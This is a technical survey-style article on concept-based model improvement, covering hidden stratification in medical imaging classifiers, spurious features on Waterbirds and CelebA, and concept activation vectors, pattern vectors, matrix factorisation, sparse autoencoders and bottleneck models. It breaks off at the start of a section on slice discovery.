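# Concept-based model improvement: finding and fixing classifier errors with human-interpretable concepts

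## Why an accurate classifier can fail on part of a class

Concept-based model improvement is a branch of machine learning that finds and corrects a trained model's errors by describing them in terms people understand. Most of the work concerns classifiers, which are models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of categories, or classes. A classifier might sort X-rays into "collapsed lung" and "no collapsed lung", or photographs into "waterbird" and "landbird". A concept is a property that people can recognise and name, and that an input has or lacks, such as a chest drain in an X-ray or water behind a bird. Concepts are useful because a classifier can score well on average and still fail on a recognisable part of a class, and the average does not show which part.

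In a well-known example, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a neural network trained on CXR-14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients with labels for 14 conditions. One of these conditions is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which is commonly treated with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out and is clearly visible on an X-ray. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that collapsed lungs without a drain were unusually common among the cases it had missed. Oakden-Rayner, also a radiologist, then labelled the test cases by whether a drain was visible.

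The network's AUC for collapsed lung was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on the cases with a drain and 0.77 on the cases without one. AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At a threshold that correctly classified half of the negative images, the network detected 99% of the collapsed lungs with drains and 85% of those without.

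A drain treats a collapsed lung, so a doctor has already diagnosed any patient who has one, and that patient is at little further risk. Patients without drains are untreated and could die from the condition, so they are the ones an automated reader would most need to catch.

### How the average hides the gap

Four in five of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so an overall score mostly measures performance on treated patients. A detector that caught every case with a drain but only half of those without one would still catch 90% of collapsed lungs, and a hospital that saw only that figure would have little reason to worry. (The reported AUC of 0.87 is not a weighted average of this kind. Weighting the two groups' AUCs of 0.94 and 0.77 by 80% and 20% would give about 0.91.) Testing on new images from the same source as the training images does not expose the problem, because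 they contain the same high proportion of drains.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification. A class contains distinct, unlabelled subgroups that affect the model's training, its scores and patient outcomes. A subgroup, such as the collapsed lungs without drains, is a set of inputs that share one or more concepts, usually within one class.

Later studies have found the same gap elsewhere. A second team found it on CXR-14 and on CheXpert, another large X-ray collection, according to the review of earlier work in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026). A third team, in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), found it in several models based on CLIP, a network that matches images with text and can classify X-rays without any training on the task. The existing drain annotations covered only images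 with a collapsed lung, so part of the third team's comparison relies on labels from a separate network they trained to detect drains in the other images.

Large models pretrained on medical images still have this problem. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) trained a simple linear classifier on each model's activations to detect small collapsed lungs, which are hard to see. Activations are the numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input, treated as a vector. Most models did well when a chest tube was present, but without one, none did better than random guessing. Further training of the networks themselves improved the results. Some detectors may well not have this gap, but a hospital cannot determine from an overall AUC whether its own detector does.

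### Four causes

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues give four reasons why a model may do badly on a subgroup. The subgroup may be rare, its labels may be poor, the features that identify it may be subtle, or it may lack a spurious feature that the rest of the class has. A spurious feature, such as the chest drain, predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it.

The team used CIFAR-100 to isolate the effects of rarity and bad labels. This benchmark contains 60,000 small photographs in 20 broad classes, each made up of five equally common subclasses. The team trained a network on the broad classes only, then tested it on each subclass separately.

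- **Rarity.** When they removed three quarters of the dolphins from the training set, accuracy on marine mammals fell from 69% to 65%. Accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%.
- **Poor labels.** When they gave a quarter of the mountain images a random label, accuracy on the broad class fell from 87% to 82%. Accuracy on mountains fell from 90% to 73%.

Even before this tampering, the worst subclass could trail its broad class by more than 30 points. Shuffling the subclass labels within each class reduced the variance between subclasses by 66% on average, so chance alone does not explain the spread.

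The causes are harder to separate in the medical results. A detector of hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994 caught 98.1% of all fractures, but only 90.0% of those that a radiologist had classed as subtle. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, so some of the shortfall may come from rarity. But rarity alone does not explain the ranking, because the detector caught 95.7% of the 29 subtrochanteric fractures (just below the hip joint), an even smaller group. The choice of measure also matters, since the gaps in sensitivity (the share of true cases caught) were statistically significant, while the differences in AUC were not.

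In MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays that radiologists had marked as normal or abnormal, a neural network performed worst on the most common of the labelled abnormalities. Degenerative joint disease had a prevalence of 43%, compared with 11% for metal implants and other hardware. Yet the network's AUC was 0.76 on degenerative disease and 0.98 on hardware, with 0.91 overall. Poor labels are one likely reason. A radiologist's review of the images found that the original labels had marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports. Another likely reason is that joint wear is easy to miss, while metal is far denser than anything else on an X-ray. The researchers doubt that this gap in performance would harm patients.

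More recent medical work supports this. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammograms, found that architectural distortion (a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue) raised the risk of a missed finding, even after accounting for breast density, race and age. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, lists hidden stratification first among the shortcomings of such systems and recommends that developers report sensitivity and specificity for each subgroup.

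The cause of a failure limits which repairs can work. Better labels might help with degenerative joints, and more examples would probably help with dolphins. Weakening a model's reliance on a concept makes sense only when the model relies on the wrong one, as it appears to with chest drains.

Reading a model's errors by eye takes a specialist's time, so Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an automatic search. For each class, they took every test image's activations just before the network's output. They ran k-means on these activations, which sorts vectors into k clusters around k central points, with k from 2 to 5. For each k, they considered only clusters of more than 100 images and kept the two whose error rates differed most. From these pairs, they chose the one whose centres were furthest apart.

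Clustering can reveal only subgroups that the activations already separate. Among the images of collapsed lungs, 84% of the low-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 17% of the high-error cluster, and a person comparing the two would probably have noticed the difference. The search failed on MURA, where the network did worst on degenerative disease. That subgroup made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one, a difference too small to draw anyone's attention to it.

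### Why training picks up spurious features

The literature also calls spurious features shortcuts, confounders, artifacts or Clever Hans features. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reading the questioners' faces. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that tries to bring these terms together, defines a spurious correlation as one in the data that links the label to a feature irrelevant to the intended task. A shortcut arises only when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation.

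Whether a feature is relevant depends on the task. If the task is to sort photographs by habitat, the background is relevant and the bird is a distraction. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, since waterbirds do spend more time on water. Others come from how people collect data, for example if every waterbird picture in a dataset carries a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does.

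Ordinary training does nothing to discourage shortcuts. It minimises the average loss over all training examples, which papers call empirical risk minimisation. In symbols, it looks for the parameters θ that minimise

(1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

where n is the number of examples, and the loss ℓ measures how wrong the model is on input xᵢ with label yᵢ. Every example counts equally, and nothing in the formula restricts which features the model may use. The survey gives several reasons why the spurious feature often wins. It may be easier to learn than the relevant one, or less noisy, in which case it is the better predictor on the training data. Very large networks have a further way out: they can memorise the few training examples that break the pattern, without learning the relevant feature well.

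### Waterbirds and CelebA

Much of the research on repairs uses two image benchmarks that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) set up to study this problem in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. For one of them, Waterbirds, they cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The backgrounds are either water (oceans and lakes) or land (forests). In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background.

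Each image has a group label, the pair of its class label and its spurious-feature label, for instance (waterbird, land background). The two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, give the number of training images in each:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| **Landbird** | 3,498 | 184 |
| **Waterbird** | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would get 4,555 of these 4,795 images right, or 95%. The 56 waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the terms in the average loss, so getting them right does little to lower the loss in ordinary training.

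The standard measure of this failure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. With ordinary training on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues got an average test accuracy of 97.3% but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. Accuracy on the training images was 100% in every group, so checking the training data would not have revealed the problem. The network had fitted the exceptions in the training data without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

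The team then strongly penalised large weights to make memorising harder. With ordinary training, accuracy on the worst group fell to 35.7% even on the training images. On test images it was 21.3%, while average accuracy was still 95.7%.

Roder and Schweighofer (2026) show in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* how much a network can learn from a few exceptions. Ordinary training on the full dataset reached 74.9% accuracy on the worst group. When they left out the 240 birds on mismatched backgrounds, accuracy on that group fell to 33.4%.

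Scores for ordinary training on Waterbirds vary widely between papers. Luo and colleagues report 73.2% accuracy on the worst group, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points over three runs. A repair's gain is therefore most informative when the same team has trained the baseline, and a gain of two or three points may be noise. Average accuracies are not always comparable either. The test set splits each type of bird equally between the two backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues reweight its groups to match the skewed training set, which raises the average, while Roder and Schweighofer report unweighted accuracy.

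CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to classify hair as blond or not blond, and the spurious feature is gender as labeled in the dataset. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues got 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group, and Luo and colleagues got 95.5% and 44.6% in 2026. CelebA is somewhat closer to a real case than Waterbirds because nobody constructed its correlation by pasting images together. But the smallest group in its test set has only 180 images, all of blond men, so one image changes the accuracy on that group by more than half a percentage point.

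Models that have never trained on Waterbirds can also do badly on it. Roder and Schweighofer tried three general-purpose models without any training on the task:

- CLIP scored 60.0% overall and 31.5% on the worst group.
- SAM 3, a model that outlines objects named in a prompt, scored 64.1% and 38.0%.
- Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, scored 86.5% and 70.6% with an instruction to ignore the background, and did much worse without it.

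The first two are generally weak on this task, so the background probably accounts for only part of their errors. The instruction's effect on Qwen3-VL is better evidence that the background misleads it.

Both benchmarks are easier to work with than most real problems because their makers knew the spurious feature in advance and every image has a group label. For the chest X-rays, nobody could compute the score on untreated patients until a radiologist thought to label the drains.

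### From finding a failure to repairing it

*A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) divides the field into methods that make a model easier to interpret and those that make it generalise better, typically by removing a bias or a confounding feature. This report covers the second group.

Concept-based model improvement roughly follows four steps: find, check, repair and retest. Someone first finds a subgroup on which the model fails, either by reading its errors or through an automatic search. They then check that the gap is real and that the suspected concept causes it. Chest drains may not explain the whole gap, for example, because collapsed lungs without them might also be smaller and fainter. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that radiologists often miss small untreated collapses because they are subtle.

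The repair can change the training data, the model's activations or the concepts that the model predicts. The model then needs to be retested on every group, not only the one that prompted the repair, because a repair can reduce errors in one group and add them in another.

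## Choosing concepts and representing them in a model

Every step of concept-based improvement needs a list of concepts, and most repairs also need a way to locate each concept inside the model. If "chest drain" is not on the list, nobody can find that a detector depends on drains. If the model's representation of drains overlaps with that of another image property, a repair aimed at drains may also change how the model handles that property.

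### Four sources of concepts

The most direct way to get concept labels is to have an expert label inputs one by one, as Oakden-Rayner did with the drains. These labels have a clear meaning, and anyone can use them to count the model's errors on inputs with and without the concept. But labeling takes a specialist's time, and experts label only what they think to look for.

Defining a concept by example is often easier. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) let a user define "striped" with a set of photographs of striped things. In some experiments, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. The concept does not have to be one of the model's classes or appear in its training data. However, the pictures may share more than the intended concept. When the team defined "CEO" by example and sorted images of stripes by their similarity to it,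 the top three were pinstripes, probably because the examples had captured business suits as well as the people wearing them.

A language model can also write the list. Someone asks it which visible properties distinguish the classes, and it returns short phrases such as "webbed feet" or "hooked bill". An image-text model such as CLIP then turns each phrase and each image into a vector, called an embedding. The score of phrase c on image x is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

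s(x, c) = E_image(x) · E_text(c) / (‖E_image(x)‖ ‖E_text(c)‖)

The phrases and their vectors form a concept bank, which needs no labelled images and is easy to extend. However, any confusion in the image-text model carries over to the scores. CLIP did badly on Waterbirds without training on the task, and a model that confuses the type of bird with the background may well confuse the bird's feet with the background too.

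A fixed list of words also leaves out information. The SpLiCE method rewrites a CLIP embedding as a sum of a few word vectors. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* that this loses a substantial part of the original information, which hurts tasks such as classification. They attribute the loss to vocabularies whose words do not match the concepts in the embeddings. Their method instead extracts directions from the image embeddings first, then names each direction with the text descriptions that score highest on it.

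Extraction of this kind is the last of the four sources. An algorithm searches the model's activations for recurring patterns, so it can find concepts that nobody had thought of. But someone has to work out what each pattern means, and some may mean nothing.

### Concept activation vectors

The simplest way to locate a concept is to look for a single unit of the network that responds to it. Network Dissection, described in Gupta and Narayanan's survey, does this using images in which people have outlined each concept. It measures how much the regions where a unit is most active overlap with the outlines. But a concept can involve many units, and often the same unit responds to several unrelated things. Most later methods therefore represent a concept as a direction in activation space, which can combine any number of units.

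The concept activation vector of Kim and colleagues is the standard example. Computing one takes four steps:

1. Collect examples with the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a comparison set without it, usually random photographs.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one chosen layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. Its boundary is a flat surface, or a straight line if there are only two activations.
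4. Take the normal to this boundary, which is the vector at right angles to it. Point it towards the examples with the concept and scale it to length 1.

The choice of layer depends on the concept. Early layers mostly represent colours and textures, and later ones represent objects and their parts.

The vector, v, makes it possible to measure how a concept affects a prediction. Let a(x) be the activations for input x, and let hₖ be the function that the rest of the network computes, from these activations to the score for class k. The sensitivity of class k to the concept is

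Sₖ(x) = ∇hₖ(a(x)) · v

The gradient ∇hₖ lists how fast the class score rises with each activation. Its dot product with v is the rate at which the score rises when the activations move in the direction of the concept. The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of the inputs in class k for which this rate is positive:

TCAV = (number of inputs in class k with Sₖ(x) > 0) / (number of inputs in class k)

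If the TCAV score of "striped" for the class "zebra" is 0.9, a small step towards "striped" in the model's activations raises the model's output for "zebra" in 90% of the zebra pictures. The TCAV score ignores the size of the increase, so a negligible increase in every picture gives the same score of 1.0 as a large one. It also describes only small steps, and adding the whole concept to an image may have a different effect.

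### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a layer has only two activations, a₁ and a₂. Stripes add 2 to a₁ and do not affect a₂, while brightness adds the same amount to both. Three photographs without stripes, at three levels of brightness, have activations (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Three photographs with stripes, at the same levels of brightness, have activations (3, 1), (4, 2) and (5, 3).

The usual classifier for this purpose is a linear support vector machine, which finds the line with the widest gap on either side. Here that line is a₁ − a₂ = 1, with a normal of about (0.71, −0.71). It classifies all six photographs correctly because subtracting a₂ from a₁ cancels out the brightness. But stripes move the activations along (1, 0), 45 degrees away from the normal.

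This error can reverse the conclusion. If the zebra score is a₁ + 2a₂, its gradient is (1, 2) everywhere, and adding stripes to any of these photographs raises the score by 2. But the sensitivity along the normal is 0.71 × 1 − 0.71 × 2 = −0.71 for every image, so the TCAV score is 0, which makes stripes appear to lower the zebra score.

### Pattern vectors

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proposed a different vector to avoid this problem. They call the normal of a separator a filter, and their alternative a pattern:

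v_pattern = cov[a, t] / σₜ²

Here t is 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for those without it, cov[a, t] is the covariance of each activation with t, and σₜ² is the variance of t. A filter predicts the concept label from all the activations, whereas a pattern predicts each activation from the concept label. Because t is either 0 or 1, the formula reduces to the average activations with the concept minus the average without it. In the example, this is (4, 2) − (2, 2) = (2, 0), which is exactly the effect of the stripes. The sensitivity along this direction is positive for every image, so the TCAV score is 1.

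Adding zero-mean noise ε to one activation doesn't change the pattern on average if ε is independent of the concept label t, because the noise contributes E[ε(t − t̄)] = 0 to the covariance, where t̄ is the average label. The noise does change the separator, which gives weight to any activation that helps cancel the noise, even one unrelated to the concept.

The units of measurement also matter. Multiplying one activation by 1,000 multiplies the concept's effect on it and the corresponding entry of the pattern by 1,000, but divides the corresponding weight in an ordinary logistic regression by 1,000.

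This protection covers only noise that is independent of the concept. If the striped photographs in the example were also brighter on average, the difference between the averages would partly reflect brightness.

To find a concept's true direction and compare the two vectors with it, Pahde and colleagues made pairs of images that were identical except for the concept. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions and brightened some hand X-rays. They also used FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds in which a single part, such as the wing or the beak, determines each class. At all 13 convolutional layers of a standard image network, the pattern pointed closer to the true direction than the separator's normal did, but the separator was better at distinguishing images with the concept from images without it.

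The TCAV scores on FunnyBirds also favoured the pattern. The class-defining part is the only valid feature, so the scores should be far from 0.5, the value for a concept with no influence. Patterns gave a perfect result on all three networks tested, and filters on only one.

The choice of vector therefore depends on its use. A pattern is better for measuring how a concept changes the activations or for removing the concept from them, while a filter may be better for deciding whether an image contains the concept.

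### Extracting concepts from activations

Methods that extract concepts look very different at first, but *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) shows that they solve versions of the same problem. Put the activations for many images, or pieces of images, into the rows of a matrix A. Then look for two matrices such that

A ≈ U Wᵀ

Each column of W is a concept's direction. Each row of U gives how much of each concept is in one image or piece. The methods differ mainly in the constraints they place on U and W.

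#### Clustering image segments

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduces ACE, the strictest method, which assigns each piece of an image exactly one concept. ACE takes a set of images from one class (50 were enough in their experiments) and segments each image three times, into about 15, 50 and 80 pieces, to capture objects, parts and textures. It enlarges each segment to the size of a full image, runs it through the network and groups the resulting activations with k-means. After discarding segments that fit their cluster badly, it treats each cluster as a concept and computes its TCAV score.

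The team applied ACE to an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For "basketball", ACE identified the players' jerseys as the most important concept, ahead of the ball, without anyone having to suspect jerseys in advance. The researchers found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they checked for that class.

The way ACE prepares segments can distort its results. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues point out in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* that resizing a segment changes its proportions, and that the plain colour around it may influence the network. They use a newer model to outline the segments and pass the outline through the network along with the image, so that most layers ignore everything outside it.

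#### Non-negative matrix factorisation

Non-negative matrix factorisation allows a piece of an image to contain several concepts. CRAFT, by Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, applies it to square crops, which need no filling. The method collects the images that the model assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, since leaving out the mistakes could hide the failures that a user is looking for. It computes the activations A of the crops and solves

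minimise ½ ‖A − U Wᵀ‖² over U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The number of concepts, which is the number of columns in U and W, is the user's choice. Because no entry can be negative, concepts can add to each other but never cancel out, and this tends to produce directions that people recognise. To find the concepts in a new image, CRAFT keeps W fixed and solves for the non-negative amounts that best reproduce the image's activations. The method needs activations that are never negative, as in the many networks that replace negative values with zero.

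If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where it is most present and repeats the factorisation on them at an earlier layer. This can split a vague concept into clearer ones.

In one of its examples, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants. The training pictures of shovels often showed people clearing snow, so the network seems to have responded to the scene and the clothes. A heatmap of important pixels would have shown which parts of the photograph influenced the network, but not which concepts it was responding to there.

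#### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can extract thousands of concepts from the activations of a large model. It is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector a into a longer vector u of feature values, most of which are zero. The decoder rebuilds the activations from them:

u = σ(W_enc a + b), â = W u

where σ is a function that sets small or negative values to zero. Training adjusts both parts to

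minimise the average of ‖a − W u‖², with u ≥ 0 and at most K non-zero values in u

Some versions replace the limit K with a penalty on the sum of the values in u. Either way, the autoencoder reconstructs each input from a few features in a large dictionary, which encourages each feature to represent one concept. A person can look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, try to name it, and switch the feature off to repair the classifier.

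*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with variants of matrix factorisation on four large vision models. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations more accurately. They also train in small batches, like other neural networks, so they can handle far more data.

Looking through thousands of features is slow, and the concept a user cares about may not have a feature of its own. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore reserves part of the autoencoder for named concepts. A model that answers questions about images decides whether each concept is present, and a segmentation model marks where it is. The reserved part learns to predict each concept's presence and location, while the remaining features can capture anything else in the activations.

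### Concept bottleneck models

The methods so far look for concepts in an already trained network, whereas a concept bottleneck model has them built in. One function, g, predicts the values of a fixed list of concepts from the input, and a second function, f, predicts the label from those values alone.

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

For a bird classifier, g might estimate "webbed feet" and "hooked bill", and f might add them up with a weight for each. Training needs examples with an input x, concept labels c and a class label y. There are three ways to do it:

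- **Independent training** fits g to predict c from x, and separately fits f to predict y from the true c. After training, f receives the predicted concepts, including errors of a kind it has never encountered.
- **Sequential training** fits g first and then fits f to the concepts that g predicts, so f can learn to allow for g's errors.
- **Joint training** fits both functions at once by minimising a combined loss:

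Σᵢ [ ℓ_label(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ ℓ_concept(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

λ sets how much weight training gives to predicting the concepts accurately, relative to predicting the label. If λ is small, the model can improve its label predictions by encoding extra information about the class in the concept values. The value named "webbed feet", for example, may then measure more than webbed feet.

This design is attractive because a person can correct a wrong concept value and have the model recompute the label, although this works only for concepts on the list. The design also does not rule out spurious features. If the list omits "water background", f cannot use the background directly, but g may still use water to predict webbed feet, because the two usually occur together.

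One can also add a bottleneck to a trained network by projecting its activations onto concept activation vectors and fitting a linear classifier to the results. Pahde and colleagues expect filters to work better than patterns here, because the task is to detect whether each concept is present.

### Entangled concepts

Concepts that often occur together are difficult to separate. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with images of one coloured bar. The researchers trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using data in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The network learned to ignore colour, and its prediction stayed the same when they changed a bar from one colour to the other. Yet the TCAV score for colour was 1.0, the highest possible.

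The likely reason is that the examples of each colour also differed in orientation. Suppose someone computes the pattern for "green" from these images, where 90% of the green bars and 10% of the red bars are vertical. If colour and orientation have separate effects on the activations, the difference between the average activations for green and red bars is the effect of colour plus 0.8 times the effect of turning a bar from horizontal to vertical. Moving the activations in that direction would raise the score for "vertical" even though colour has no influence on it. Using equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars in each colour would remove the effect of orientation from the difference.

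Goyal and colleagues propose measuring the causal concept effect instead:

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

The notation do(C = 1) means adding the concept to the image while leaving everything else unchanged. Selecting images that already have the concept is different, because those images may also differ in other ways. For the bars, changing the colour and averaging the differences in the network's output gave the correct answer, zero.

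Real photographs are harder to edit so cleanly. The team trained a generative model to produce pairs of images with and without a concept, but such a model can pick up the same correlations, for example by drawing cars whenever it draws bicycles. The accuracy of an estimate from generated images therefore depends on how well the model isolates the concept.

High accuracy in separating the examples does not show that a model uses a concept either. *Best of both worlds* (2021) also used coloured bars and trained one network to recognise orientation and another to recognise colour. In the orientation network, a linear classifier could identify colour perfectly from the activations of all three layers, although the network did not use colour. In the colour network, orientation was barely detectable, with an AUC of 0.51 to 0.59, so a network may either keep or discard information it does not need.

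Extracted features can also be entangled. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) tested this in the language model Gemma-2-2B in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. For each of four parts of speech, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation, then measured how much the four lists overlapped. The overlap was about 38% for the model's own units and 18% for the features of a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of about 16,000. A larger dictionary reduced the overlap further. Switching off one of the shared features could still affect all four parts of speech.

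A unit that is active for several concepts can still distinguish them by how active it is. The researchers therefore also compared the full distributions of activations, using a score from 0 (identical for all concepts) to 1 (completely separate). On parts of speech, the average score was 0.34 for the model's own units, 0.54 for the smaller autoencoder and 0.60 for one with about 65,000 features.

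For images, a concept's location provides another test. Ding and colleagues trained the reserved part of their autoencoder on facial concepts only, then rebuilt the network's activations from that part alone. If the reserved part represents only facial concepts, it will rebuild the face better than the background. At three layers of an image network, the error was 40% to 47% higher on the background than on the face. For an earlier method that did not use the concepts' locations, the two errors were about equal.

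### Concepts that change with the examples or the seed

Any two sets of images produce a concept activation vector, even if both are random. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues compute the vector many times, typically 500, with a new set of random comparison images each time. They use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. If it does not, they reject the concept.

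This test replaces the comparison images but keeps the concept examples, so it can repeatedly miss a flaw that all the examples share. With hundreds of runs, even a very small difference from 0.5 can be statistically significant. It therefore makes sense to repeat the test with a second, independently collected set of examples and to report the effect size. Gupta and Narayanan review a variant that fits several classifiers to different random samples and averages their directions, which reduces the dependence on any one sample.

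*Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that vectors for the same concept at different layers can have different effects on the model, and that a vector can depend on where the concept appears in the image. For example, if every example shows a chest drain on the left, the resulting vector may not be useful for drains on the right.

Extracted concepts can change even when the data stay the same. Fel and colleagues (2025) trained the same sparse autoencoder four times with different random seeds. They matched the features of each pair of runs as closely as possible and averaged the cosine similarity of the matches. For one widely used design, the average was only about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical dictionaries. The researchers interpret this as roughly half of the concepts surviving a change of seed. It could also mean that most features changed somewhat, so it is better to check the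 particular feature that a repair depends on.

To fix this, they require every direction in the dictionary to be a weighted average of real activation vectors. This makes the dictionaries about as stable as those of the older methods, and a slightly looser version reconstructs the activations as well as a standard autoencoder does.

A deeper reason for the instability is that activations alone may not determine which concepts produced them, as *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) shows. In a simplified version of one of its examples, an activation takes the value u half of the time and v the other half. One explanation is that two concepts are equally common, and one always produces u while the other always produces v. Another is that a concept present 75% of the time produces u in two thirds of cases and v in the rest, while a second concept,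 present 25% of the time, always produces v. Both explanations give u half of the time, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

A unique answer requires further assumptions, for instance about how the concepts are distributed or how they combine. Squires and Ravikumar work out which assumptions are enough. This matters for repairs because the same edit to a "concept" changes the activations differently depending on which explanation the algorithm returned.

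### Missing and meaningless concepts

A list can contain only sound concepts and still leave out what the model mainly relies on. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a completeness score to measure this. They compute each input's concept scores, discard everything else, and train a small network to turn the scores back into activations. The rest of the original model then predicts the label from these. The completeness score is

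η = (A_concepts − A_random) / (A_model − A_random)

where A_concepts is the best accuracy achievable in this way, A_model is the accuracy of the original model and A_random is the accuracy of guessing. If a model is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 10% of the time, and the concept scores allow 70%, then η is 60/80, or 0.75.

A set of concepts with high TCAV scores is not necessarily complete. Conversely, TCAV may miss concepts that a model needs. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 if an odd number of concepts are present. Each concept is present half of the time, independently of the others. Knowing all but one of the concepts doesn't help predict the output, so η stays at 0 until the last concept is added, then rises to 1. TCAV would probably rate every one of these concepts as unimportant, because each raises the output as often as it lowers it. Yeh and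 colleagues divide the credit among concepts using Shapley values, which average how much each concept adds to completeness over all possible orders of adding them.

Training an extra network takes time. For a single yes-or-no concept and a model with two classes, *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) reduces the main term of the score to a formula that needs only averages:

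S = ½ + ½ Σ_ℓ |E[h(x) | c(x) = ℓ]| · P(c(x) = ℓ)

Both the prediction h and the concept c take the values +1 and −1, and the sum runs over the two values ℓ of the concept. Suppose half of the inputs have the concept, and the model predicts +1 for 90% of those with it and 30% of those without it. The average prediction is then 0.8 for inputs with the concept and −0.4 for inputs without it, so S = ½ + ½(0.4 + 0.2) = 0.8. Someone who knew only whether the concept was present could guess the model's prediction correctly 80% of the time.

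Grobrügge and colleagues use a definition that needs no extra network. They split the final-layer activations into one part for each concept and a remainder that no concept covers. Their contributions add up exactly to the class score, so the size of the remainder shows how much the concepts leave unexplained.

A set of concepts can be nearly complete and still mean nothing to people. A large enough set of arbitrary directions can preserve nearly all the information in the activations, which gives it a completeness score close to 1. Only people can judge whether a concept is meaningful, and Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 participants about the concepts from ACE. In one test, participants saw six image segments and picked the one that did not belong. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts.

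In another test, participants described each concept in one word. On average, 56% of them chose the most common word or a synonym. People can therefore agree that segments belong together without agreeing on what they show. This matters when one person names a concept and another uses the name to decide on a repair.

A statistical test can at least rule out concepts that are only noise. Zhao and colleagues assume that real concepts make some directions in the embedding space more common than others, whereas pure noise is spread evenly across all directions. They rotate each embedding at random while keeping its length, which removes any such pattern, and compare the original data with many rotated copies. CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet photographs clearly differed from the rotated copies. Embeddings of pure-noise images did not, with p-values of 0.62 and 0.81 on the two measures used. The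 test applies to the embeddings as a whole, so a person still has to look at each extracted concept to decide whether it is meaningful.

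## Finding the subgroups on which a model fails

An error slice is a subgroup on which a model's error rate is clearly above its average. Slice discovery is the automatic search for error slices that nobody has labelled. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a k-means search that grouped images by activations alone and compared error rates only afterwards. It missed the degenerative joints. Newer methods either use the errors during the search or describe the images in words first.

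Methods for this task take a trained model and a set of labelled examples, and return one or more groups of examples, called slices, on which the model does poorly. In its experiments, *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) required the model to be more than ten percentage points less accurate inside a slice than outside it. A slice must also be coherent, meaning that its members share a concept that a person would recognise. Without this requirement, the set of all the model's mistakes would qualify, since its accuracy is zero, but it would explain nothing about why the model fails.

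The examples should not come from the training set, because a network can fit those images perfectly, as happened on Waterbirds, leaving no mistakes to search.

### Grouping by embedding and error

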